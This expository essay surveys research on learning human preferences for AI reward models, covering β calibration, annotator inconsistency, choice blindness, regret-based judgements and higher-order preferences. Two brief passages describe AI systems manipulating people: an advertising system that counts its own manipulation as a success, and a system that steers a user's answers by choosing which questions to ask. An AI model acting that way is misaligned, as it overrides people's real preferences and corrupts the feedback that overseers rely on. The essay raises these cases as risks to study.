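Measuring how much damage a wrong assumption does requires knowing the true reward, so Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people in *Human irrationality*. They started from the Bellman equation, in which a perfectly rational planner values each action by its immediate reward plus the value of what it makes possible later. They then altered one part of the equation at a time. For example, a shortsighted person ignored everything beyond the next few steps, and an optimist exaggerated the chance of good outcomes. A program observed up to 30 steps of each person's behaviour and calculated the probability of each possible reward function.

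When the program wrongly assumed that biased people were noisy-rational, it could end up further from the truth than if it had not observed them at all. For example, a shortsighted woman might walk to a small prize nearby because she can't see a large one further away. An observer who thinks she can see both will conclude that she values the small prize almost as much as the large one, and he will become more confident of this each time she walks to it.

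In many cases, a program that was given the kind of bias the person had, but not its strength, still did much better than one that assumed the person was noisily rational.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased people could be easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones, if the program knew the bias. In a simulated driving task, the program had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic almost the same way under all four, so the program learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when she cared enough about speed, and merged normally otherwise. Her driving gave the program about half of the information it needed.

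Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. An annotator who never errs picks the better answer whether it is slightly better or much better. If she makes random errors and β is known, how often she errs reveals how much better the answer is.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) investigated the common practice of setting β to 1. In simulations, they gave each person a known reward function to pursue and estimated β from how well the person did. They then used that estimate to infer an unknown reward. When people's feedback was very noisy, this worked much better than setting β to 1, and almost as well as knowing the true β.

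Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. To see why, suppose that A is a point better than B and that an annotator's true β is 1. An observer knows that one answer is a point better but not which. He sees ten judgements, and she has either a typical day or an unlucky one. His final odds depend on the β he assumes:

| Assumed β | Typical day: 7 for A, 3 for B | Unlucky day: 4 for A, 6 for B |
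|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 to 1 that A is better | 1.5 to 1 that B is better |
| 1 | 55 to 1 that A is better | 7 to 1 that B is better |
| 5 | 485 million to 1 that A is better | 22,000 to 1 that B is better |

A learner that assumes too high a β will be almost certain of something false after a day of misleading feedback, while one that assumes too low a β learns slowly but can still correct its mistakes. A low β also causes problems, particularly when the system chooses which kind of feedback to request. In one of the simulations, people were very reliable at comparisons and very unreliable at demonstrations, and a system that assumed a β of 1 for both did worse, partly because it requested the wrong kind.

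Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped with shortsighted people and with people who cared only about the best moment of an experience, but not with optimists. In one case with extremely shortsighted people, the fitted model matched their behaviour closely and gave a stable β. It still failed to recover their rewards, because many different reward functions matched the behaviour equally well. Developers therefore cannot check an inferred reward by seeing whether the model predicts people's choices.

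Finally, they tested seven people aged 21 to 58. Each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The researchers made the demonstrations difficult by making the controls sometimes slip. Fitting β improved what the program learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

Seven people are a very small sample, and they were pursuing goals the researchers had given them. Calibrating β on assigned goals measures how reliably people carry out a task, which may differ from how reliably they judge by their own values. Researchers cannot calibrate β on people's own values without already knowing those values. Chan and colleagues gave the same reason for not testing real people, since a researcher who was wrong about someone's biases would infer the wrong reward and then check the results against it.

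### People who are still learning what they like

The models described so far also assume that a person's behaviour reflects a fixed level of skill. But people often learn what they like by trying things. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before deciding that she likes thrillers most. A recommendation system that treats all her choices alike will overestimate how much she likes the films she tried and disliked.

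They study a viewer who finds out how much she enjoys each film she picks, and a predictor who sees only her picks. What the predictor can learn about her tastes depends on how she learns about them herself.

The first kind of viewer is a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall compared with always picking the best option shrinks towards zero. The predictor can learn which genre she likes best by assuming it is the one she picked last. If each film is worth between 0 and 1, his total shortfall will then be at most one point more than hers. But he may never learn anything else about her preferences. If she picks a thriller every time, he can't tell whether she hates comedies or likes every genre equally and has never had a reason to switch.

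The second kind of viewer becomes noisy-rational over time. Her estimates of her own enjoyment become accurate, but she continues to pick lesser options sometimes. The predictor can then recover the whole reward function from how often she picks each genre:

r(A) − r(B) = (1/β)·log(number of times she picked A / number of times she picked B)

Suppose she eventually picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. If β is 1, the true gap between thrillers and documentaries is log 6, or 1.79. But if she spread her first 30 films evenly over the three genres, then after 100 films she will have seen 52 thrillers and 17 documentaries, and the predictor will estimate the gap at 1.12. After 1,000 films, his estimate will be 1.71. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that his average error shrinks as she watches more films, provided she learns fast enough and tries every option. Their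 guarantee is weaker when she seldom picks some options.

These theorems relax the assumption that people are good at getting what they want from the start, but keep the other assumptions. The predictor still needs to know β, and if he assumes it is 1 when it is really 3, all his estimated gaps are three times too large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that the noisy-rational viewer is an unrealistic model of someone with limited abilities, because she would have to know her rewards perfectly to follow the formula exactly.

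They also assume that the viewer has a fixed reward to discover. If Slovic is right that people often construct their preferences, she may be acquiring a taste for thrillers rather than finding out that she had one. A predictor who used this model would conclude that anyone who became more consistent with practice had learned what they wanted all along.

The difference matters when the AI system influences what the person learns. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the products very much. The customers could have acted rationally, wanting the products once they had seen the advertisements. Or the advertisements could have left what they wanted unchanged and made them worse at getting it. A system that assumes people are roughly rational in every situation will favour the first explanation and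 count its manipulation as a success.

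## Whether annotators' answers fit the model

If an annotator's judgements reflect a fixed reward, she should give the same response a similar rating each time she sees it. In two collections of real feedback, annotators often did not. Other experiments have found that people's answers depend on more than the reward, including how well they expect the AI system to perform. Some researchers have responded by training people to give answers that fit the model, and others by changing the model to discount answers that look biased. These remedies may help people express their preferences, but they may also replace those preferences with a standard, set by a researcher or a language model, for what they should prefer.

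### Rating the same thing twice

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. In PRISM, people rate chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a prompt is on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The median rate of inconsistency per annotator was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

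The two PRISM figures differ because some people rated many more similar pairs than others. If half of the annotators contradicted themselves at least 56% of the time, they supplied at most 241 of the 683 pairs. The other half supplied the rest and were much more consistent. Many annotators are therefore inconsistent, but contradictory answers make up a smaller share of the data than the median suggests.

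The PluriHarms figure has a different problem, because it includes pairs of prompts that annotators should have rated differently. Its 673 observations come from seven pairs, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. The other three pairs differed only in wording, so they are a fairer test. An annotator's two ratings of these were more than 15 points apart in 29% of cases and more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and raise its reactivity while ignoring alarms. The same annotator gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by adjusting the boron and suppressing the automatic shutdown. These requests are about equally dangerous, but someone who knows little about reactors might take the second for a question about efficiency. If so, the annotator had a false belief about the prompt,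 and a sentence of explanation would have corrected the rating.

Inconsistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, with the more consistent half giving ratings about 13 points higher on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Random error around a shared reward should not push ratings in one direction. But someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and anyone whose ratings are mostly near 100 has little room to contradict herself. Removing inconsistent annotators may therefore leave the severe ones, whether or not their preferences are any clearer. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether doing so would improve a reward model.

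### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave answers that were barely related. He called such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from three other kinds of answer. They classified 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart:

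| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a wish to complete the task | A reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A preference assembled on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | 4 |
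| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet firm | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person got 63 and 85 | 1 |

They argue that each kind of answer needs different treatment. Developers should drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, fix the task or screen the annotators where ratings are artefacts, and train on genuine preferences. A noise model with more parameters would not separate these kinds, because it would treat an answer that contains no information about values as a less precise version of one that does.

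The counts are weak evidence about feedback in general, since the researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent. They also relied largely on the content of a reply to explain its ratings. They called a rating a non-attitude if the reply gave no plausible basis for a preference, and a constructed preference if people could reasonably judge the reply in several ways. Their finding that every inconsistent rating of generic content was a non-attitude is therefore nearly true by definition. The person who rated the greeting may have had no preference, or may have liked a friendly reply on one occasion and found it useless on another.

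### Whether consistency is the right test

Ghafouri and colleagues say that genuine preferences tend to be stable over time, stay the same when a question is reworded, predict behaviour and fit with a person's related attitudes. If stability is part of what "genuine" means, inconsistent answers cannot express genuine preferences, by definition. Anyone applying these criteria would then be assuming that a person's real preferences are those of a consistent chooser, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden dispute.

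Stability might instead be a sign of a genuine preference, but it can also appear without one. An annotator who always picks the longer answer in order to finish early will pass any test of consistency. So will one who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant "supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge the second case and say that other methods are needed to detect it, such as interviewing annotators about how they read the criteria.

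An annotator can also have real preferences without rating consistently. Someone who enjoys flattery but wishes she did not may rate the same flattering answer 80 on Monday and 30 on Tuesday. She has two real preferences and knows which she would rather act on. A developer who discarded her ratings as non-attitudes would lose both. Ghafouri and colleagues allow for some variation of this kind. They accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may weakly prefer A, and that training on this preference can be defensible.

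Other evidence can help decide such cases without treating stability as the standard. Developers could offer a "no preference" button, since surveys get very different results when they include a "don't know" option. They could check whether someone's ratings predict which chatbot she goes back to. They could also show her both of her ratings and ask whether she thinks one was a mistake, which would apply Gilboa's test to feedback. The last check works only if people can tell which judgements are their own.

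### Defending an answer one did not choose

In 2005 Petter Johansson and his colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the experiment to feedback on chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. After half of their choices, they saw a new page that presented one answer as the one they had selected and asked why they had selected it. On four of these ten pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

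Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. In one case, a participant had picked a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The justification page showed the rejected answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Wu used language models to work out which answer each justification described:

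- 18 pointed out the swap.
- 69 described the answer that the participant had originally picked.
- 42 described the answer on the screen, which the participant had rejected.
- 71 were too vague to match to either answer.

In the 42 cases, participants gave reasons that could not have led to their choice, because those reasons came from the other answer. This is good evidence that people can be wrong about why they chose something. A developer therefore cannot verify an annotator's preference by asking her to justify it.

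The experiment does not show that participants lacked a preference when they chose. Someone may have a sound reason for picking one of two insurance policies and a minute later fail to recognise which one she picked. Wu's participants had just read two unfamiliar texts, and the justification page showed only one of them, with no label to compare against the original choice. The 69 justifications that described the original answer suggest that many participants remembered what they liked about it, even though they did not object to the page. Some may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Others may have cared little about the difference, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, not much better than chance.

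The swaps also didn't make any labels wrong, because Wu made them after the participants had chosen, and an ordinary annotation platform would have recorded the original choices. To test whether labels are unstable, a researcher would have to give people the same pair again without reminding them of their first answer, which Wu lists as future work.

The result weakens Gilboa's test, because a person who stands by a choice after reflection may be standing by whatever she believes she chose. Wu cites experiments in which people later preferred the face they were told they had picked, and others in which experimenters secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, which shifted their voting intentions. Annotators who see their earlier ratings might likewise adopt them, and an experimenter would count this as endorsement.

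### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured how much damage many wrong labels would do. The experiment used about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot answers that Anthropic had published. Wu randomly swapped between 10% and 50% of the labels and trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

The noisy-rational formula explains most of what happened. Suppose annotators pick A over B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1 when β is 1. If someone swaps 20% of the labels at random, A's share becomes:

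0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27% = 64%

The inferred gap falls from 1 to 0.57, but A is still ahead. Random swapping at any rate below 50% shrinks the better answer's lead without reversing it. Accuracy, which counts only how often the reward model ranks a pair correctly, should therefore fall much more slowly than the size of the gaps. In the small model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when Wu swapped 10% of the labels and by 4.5 when Wu swapped 30%, but the average gap had already halved at 16%. In the larger model, the average gap halved at 33%.

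Smaller gaps are harmless if they all shrink by the same proportion, which is the same as lowering β. But in practice, a weaker signal makes it easier for a reward model to learn irrelevant patterns. When Wu swapped half the labels, so that they contained no information about quality, the small model still tended to give longer answers higher scores.

To see whether this would affect a chatbot, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each corrupted reward model to select the answer it scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. When half of the labels had been swapped, the selected answers were no better than random ones. But the corrupted model's score for the answer it selected rose steadily as the number of answers to choose from grew. This would happen with any scoring rule, because the highest of 64 scores is usually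 higher than the highest of two. Developers who watched only that score would think the chatbot was improving.

Errors probably concentrate on close calls, so Wu also swapped only the 30% of pairs whose scores from the uncorrupted reward model differed least. The small model then reversed its ranking on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest differences. But this result overstates the harm confused annotators would do, because people who cannot tell two answers apart will get about half of such pairs wrong, whereas Wu swapped all of them.

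### Good decisions and good outcomes

An annotator may also have a clear and stable preference but be answering a different question from the one that developers have in mind. This can happen when she compares sequences of actions, such as two routes that a delivery van might take. Developers usually assume that she prefers the route with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how good the decisions were, which they measure by regret. In this technical sense, regret is not a feeling. It is the amount by which a sequence of actions falls short of the best that was possible:

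regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

R is the reward collected along the way, and V is the highest total that the van could still earn from a given position.

Suppose each move costs a point, a coin is worth a point, and the destination is worth 50. The van starts five moves from the destination, so the best possible total is 45. An annotator sees three moves of each route:

| Route | Reward so far | Best still to come | Regret |
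|---|---|---|---|
| Three moves towards the destination | −3 | 48 | 0 |
| Three moves away from it, collecting two coins | −1 | 42 | 4 |

If she goes by summed reward and β is 1, she will pick the detour 88% of the time, but if she goes by regret, she will pick the direct route 98% of the time. Developers who wrongly assume that she goes by summed reward will conclude that she dislikes coins, because both routes have three moves and differ only in the coins.

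Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices in a game of this kind better than summed reward did, and that it led to AI systems that played better. They also proved that, with unlimited data from people who judge by regret, developers can recover a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one. This is not always possible when people judge by summed reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a later paper by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people with no special training picked the route with less regret 69% of the time and the route with more reward so far 54% of the time.

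These people were not being irrational. Someone watching a robot buy a lottery ticket can consistently judge either whether the ticket won or whether buying it was sensible. Her answers look noisy only to an observer who assumes she is answering the other question, much as the polite dinner guest looks inconsistent to an observer who does not know about his manners. The two questions differ when annotators judge a long conversation or an assistant's work over many steps, but not when they compare single chatbot answers with nothing to follow, which is still the usual case.

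### What people expect the AI to do next

Using regret also means assuming that the AI system will act perfectly after the sequence the annotator has seen, but she may doubt this. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff, where it earns 10 points if it arrives and loses 100 if it goes over the edge, or a long road, where it safely earns 5. If she thinks the car has a 1% chance of going over, the cliff road is worth 8.9 points on average and she should prefer it. If she thinks the chance is 10%, the cliff road is worth −1 and she should prefer the long road, even though her reward function is the same.

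Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether people take the AI's abilities into account. Some participants first watched a self-driving car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, others watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a third group saw neither video. All then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, either faster or more cautiously. The researchers analysed 46 people in each group and used only the answers that participants said they were extremely confident about.

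People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious about 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious. Neither group differed clearly from the people who had seen no video. The crash may have made people more afraid of accidents without changing their opinion of this car. But GPT-4 rated what they wrote about the car's skills as more critical.

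If beliefs do affect answers, an annotator should ideally judge by how well the system will perform after training. Dandekar and colleagues simulated this in a grid with cliffs, where the AI sometimes moved at random. When it moved at random half the time, it scored −7.4 on average if the simulated annotator knew this, and −8.5 if the annotator expected perfect play. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, it did better with an annotator who expected perfect play.

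The practical advice is to show annotators what the current system can do. Dandekar and colleagues count this as manipulation if the examples are unrepresentative. A developer who hides the crashes would get answers that favour fast driving, and the annotators would object if they found out. An unselected sample gives them information they would want and lets them decide how much risk to accept.

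People may also answer differently when they know they are teaching an AI system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people overrode their own judgements to teach an AI system norms they wanted it to follow. Someone who would take an unfair share might reward the AI for sharing equally. Her feedback would then be a poor guide to her own behaviour, but perhaps a better guide to her higher-order preferences.

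### Training people to fit the model

Developers usually deal with a poor fit by changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried changing the answers. Their participants learned a delivery game with known points, like the example with the coins, and then compared routes. The researchers tried to get some of them to judge by summed reward and others by regret:

- They displayed each route's total reward or regret next to it.
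- They taught people to calculate one of these quantities, and gave them practice with corrections.
- They gave the same lessons but then tested people in a different game, about a spaceship.
- They changed only the question, from which path people preferred to which had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making".

The table shows how often people's choices followed the rule that the researchers had in mind, compared with a control group:

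| Intervention | Rule | Control group | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Summed reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Summed reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training in a different game | Summed reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Summed reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

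Displaying the quantity worked well, but developers can do this only if they already know the reward function they are trying to learn. Training worked for both rules in the game used for training, but carried over to the spaceship game only for summed reward. People who had learned about regret found it harder to concentrate in the spaceship game, perhaps because regret takes more work to calculate. Untrained people's answers there were also already close to the regret rule, which left less room to improve. Rewording the question had a clear effect only for summed reward.

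In another version of the game, with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, new questions had no clear effect on the answers they were meant to change. Asking which path people would prefer "to start with" was meant to make them judge by outcomes, including where the van ended up, but it moved them significantly towards judging by regret. Developers should therefore test whether a question has the intended effect before relying on it.

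Except in the first experiment, each group had only nine or ten people, who made about 50 comparisons each. The researchers also excluded many participants who had not understood the game or were not paying attention, including 33 of the 60 in the question experiment. The reward functions learned from the answers usually led to better play than those from the control groups, but not always. People trained in summed reward followed the rule more closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers in the same game did worse.

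Participants also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 4.2 for summed reward and 6.3 for regret in the delivery game, and 4.8 and 6.6 in the spaceship game. The people taught summed reward agreed with their rule less, even though they followed it in 86% of their choices, compared with 73% for regret. Following a model therefore doesn't show that someone endorses it. The lessons in summed reward told people not to choose a path on the grounds that the van might do better later, which they would otherwise have considered.

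A defender of the training could say that it only teaches people a code. Someone who thinks of her pay by the month can still write her annual income on a form, and she misleads no one as long as everyone knows what the number means. An annotator who knows that developers will read her answer as "more points so far" can report that truthfully and still think the other route is better. The participants were asked only whether the rule picked out the better path. Some who disagreed with the rule might have accepted it as a code, particularly if using it produced an AI system that played as they wanted.

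This defence works for the delivery game because the researchers assigned the points and could check that they had not changed. Real annotators have their own values. If a developer trains them to ignore the tone of an answer, those who care about tone are expressing the developer's reward function rather than encoding their own. Still, an annotator who enjoys flattery but wishes she did not might welcome a different question, such as which answer would be better for her. To find out, developers could show annotators what an AI system learns from their answers to each version of the question, and let them choose between the versions.

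### Trusting some answers less

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) change β rather than the annotators. They start from the premise that nobody is equally reliable on every question. In a well-known problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read that Linda is outspoken and studied philosophy, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second option, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A reward model trained on their answers would learn to score the wrong answer higher.

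Horter and colleagues ask a language model to judge how likely it is that a bias influenced the annotator's choice. If D is that probability, they set:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the chance of bias at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply β falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, an answer with a 20% chance of being biased gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05.

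Suppose three annotators pick the biased answer about Linda and one picks the correct one. If β is 1 for all four, the best-fitting reward model scores the biased answer 1.1 points higher. If β is 0.05 for the three and 0.95 for the fourth, it scores the correct answer about 2.5 points higher.

The judge looks at the annotator's answer as well as the question, so that an annotator who avoids the trap keeps her full influence. But this changes what β means. In the noisy-rational model, β has to be the same whichever option she picks. If the correct answer is 2 points better and β depends on her choice as above, the formula gives her an 87% chance of picking the correct answer and a 48% chance of picking the other. These add up to more than 100%, so they can't be the probabilities of her choices. In this method, β is instead a weight that the judge sets according to whether it approves of her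 answer.

Horter and colleagues simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four on multiple-choice tests for about 30 biases. Before training on this feedback, a language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β lowered that to 1.8%, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%. Accuracy on an unrelated test of truthfulness hardly changed. Even when the simulated annotators preferred the biased answer five times out of six, the model trained with the adjusted β was right 53.5% of the time.

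Most of this improvement probably came from the judge. The gain over a fixed β exceeded 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but was a point or less for the four where it was little better than chance. The main comparisons were with fixed and random values of β, not with a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, without annotators. If that model did equally well, the method would be a way of overruling human feedback when a language model's judgment is better. The experiment also used no real annotators, so it doesn't show how often people's feedback contains such biases or whether they would want it corrected.

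Horter and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's answers only where long-established experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is convincing for the Linda problem, because most people who give the wrong answer presumably want to say which option is more probable, and a lower β helps them do so. It is less convincing for sunk costs, which one of the test collections also includes. A woman who sits through a dull play because she paid for the ticket may know that the money is gone and still dislike wasting what she bought. If she would stand by her choice after hearing the economist's argument, lowering β replaces her preference with the economist's.

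Developers could separate these cases by applying Gilboa's test to a sample of answers the judge marks as biased. They would explain the alleged bias to the annotator, let her defend or withdraw her answer, and lower β only for the kinds of bias that lead most annotators to withdraw. They should also tell some annotators that a sound answer was biased. If annotators withdraw sound answers just as readily, they are deferring to the judge, and their agreement does not show that the correction helps them express what they prefer.

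## Building higher-order preferences into the model

Ruth and Martin each use a news service that offers them two articles at a time, one sensational and one serious. Over 100 comparisons, each of them picks the sensational article 80 times. Ruth likes gossip and is content to like it. Martin wishes he preferred the serious articles. With β set to 1, the noisy-rational model gives both readers the same reward gap:

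r(sensational) − r(serious) = log(80/20) = 1.39

More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish the two readers. A lower β for biased answers would not help either, because neither reader has misjudged an article. To learn Martin's higher-order preference, developers need other evidence, such as what he says about his choices or asks the service to change.

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that social media feeds frustrate people's second-order desires because they rely on behaviour that carries little information about those desires. He quotes a simplified formula for ranking posts:

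value = 1·P(like) + 3·P(comment) + 10·P(share) + 4·(expected viewing time) − 6·P(fake account) − 7·P(low-quality news) − 10·P(clickbait)

The first four terms predict what the reader will do, based largely on what he and similar people have done before. The last three describe the post, so they are the same for every reader. The clickbait penalty happens to push Martin's feed in the direction he wants, but it reflects the platform's standard of quality, and Ruth's feed gets the same penalty.

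Knowing that Martin has the wish is not enough to decide what to show him. He may want to see fewer sensational articles, or he may want to learn to enjoy serious ones. If he is like the smoker, for whom the worst option is to abstain while still craving cigarettes, a feed of only serious articles would make him miserable.

### Disowning a headline

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants, has suggested that AI systems should learn higher-order preferences directly. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, he starts with the preferences that fit a person's choices and corrects them for bias. An influence counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one. She may not want it to influence her, as with a prejudice, or she may want her decisions to have a property they lack, such as consistency from week to week.

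Suppose the service shows both readers the same articles with plain headlines, and each picks the sensational story only 35 times in 100. The reward gap falls to log(35/65), or −0.62, so the original headlines added about two points. This experiment measures how much the headlines affect choices, but it doesn't show whether that influence is a bias. Ruth says that a good headline is half the fun, so her reward gap stays at 1.39. Martin says that headlines should not affect what he reads, so his becomes −0.62, and the serious articles get the higher reward.

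Armstrong allows for several levels of preferences, with higher-order preferences overruling lower ones. He retells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie when the choice was apple or blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard there was also cherry. Many people would rather not choose like that, so they might endorse independence of irrelevant alternatives. But someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy violates this axiom, and she would probably make an exception to it. Armstrong treats the exception as a third-order preference.

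*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) instead fixes the axioms in advance. It argues that rules such as transitivity are widely accepted, and that an AI system that copied a person's intransitive answers would imitate her oversights when it should serve her interests. It favours questioning methods that rule out intransitive answers. For example, a questionnaire could record that she prefers A to C once she has chosen A over B and B over C. But if she would in fact have picked C over A and stood by it, as many participants in the Bonn experiment stood by their intransitive choices, nobody would find out. The axioms don't help with Ruth and Martin either, since both can satisfy them.

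### One conflict, two wordings

Armstrong later suggested how a person's rationality should enter the process. The system finds two preferences that conflict, explains the conflict to the person and takes her verdict. It could put Martin's conflict to him in either of these ways:

- You want to understand public affairs, but four out of five articles you open are about scandals. Should we show you more serious articles?
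- You read for twenty minutes after work, and you usually pick something light. Should we replace it with articles you feel you ought to read?

Both descriptions are accurate, and Martin might well answer yes to the first and no to the second. Armstrong proposes trying many wordings and looking at the spread of answers. If Martin says yes to nine wordings out of ten, and the wordings cover most of the relevant arguments, then yes is a strong candidate for his considered view. If his answer depends on the order of the arguments or how long he has to think, his preference is probably weak.

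The spread also depends on who writes the wordings. If a gossip publisher writes eight of the ten, Martin may say no to most of them, and picking at random from a slanted set does not make the result fair. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) generalize this objection. They argue that anyone who corrects preferences, including by appeal to preferences about preferences, has to bring in outside standards, such as what counts as full information. Nobody can ask about every comparison, so even choosing the questions requires some idea of what people value. They would rather model people's values explicitly, along with the reasons for them, though they acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical.

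An AI system that chose its own questions could also manipulate the answers. If it scored well whenever it satisfied Martin's higher-order preferences, it could score well by asking questions that led him to endorse gossip. Armstrong suggests using data that the system cannot influence, such as Martin's behaviour over the past year. But Martin may not have mentioned his wish all year, and working out what he would have said if asked brings back the problem of choosing the question.

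Being rational is only one way to resolve a conflict between preferences. Martin could look for the better argument, but he could also side with the preference that feels more like his own, or live with both. Armstrong would let reasoned verdicts dominate only if the person puts great weight on being rational. Martin may reject the conclusion of an argument for giving up gossip even if he can't find the flaw in it. Armstrong thinks this can be sensible, especially for people with little practice at judging arguments.

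### Reflecting with a chatbot

Researchers have begun to test whether conversation helps people express what they want. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that learns a separate reward model for each person. In their first study, 21 participants watched a blue figure gather apples in a small grid of orchards, each belonging to a different figure, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. The procedure had four steps:

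1. The participant explained what was respectful or disrespectful in a varied set of examples.
2. A language model guessed which features she was relying on and suggested others she might consider. She said which of them mattered to her and why.
3. The system showed her the new example it was least sure about, and she explained her judgement of that one too.
4. A language model read the whole conversation and used it to classify further examples.

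In a second study, nine people told the system whom a self-driving car should spare when someone was going to be harmed. In both studies, participants then labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers compared those labels with the system's. The system was 9–12% more accurate than a version that used examples and explanations without the reflective dialogue.

The improvement is hard to interpret because the participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue. If the language model asked a participant whether it mattered who owned the orchard, the question may have helped her express a standard she already held, or it may have given her a new one. The system would predict her labels better in either case.

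The participants were also judging someone else's conduct, while Martin's problem is with his own tastes. A closer test would ask people which of their own habits an AI system should indulge.

### A feed that clicks for its user

In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested something closer to Martin's case. Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a stream of short videos. Users tell it what they want to see more of or avoid, and it asks them about borderline videos as they scroll. It also suggests preferences. For example, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it may ask whether she wants to avoid video game clips.

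Compass then adds and removes videos, and it simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's own algorithm. This exploits the assumption that behaviour reveals preference. If a feed simply counted Martin's choices, and the extension added 100 simulated choices of serious articles, the feed would count 80 sensational choices and 120 serious ones. It would infer a reward gap of −0.41 and treat him as someone who prefers serious articles, which is the preference he wants to have.

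Fifteen people took part in a ten-day trial. Some used Compass, and the rest used a version that did nothing until they took the initiative. The differences were large:

| | Compass | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of times a user refined her preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |

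A single refinement among seven people would give an average of 0.14. People who have to remember their higher-order preferences while scrolling seem to act on them only rarely, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that they are content.

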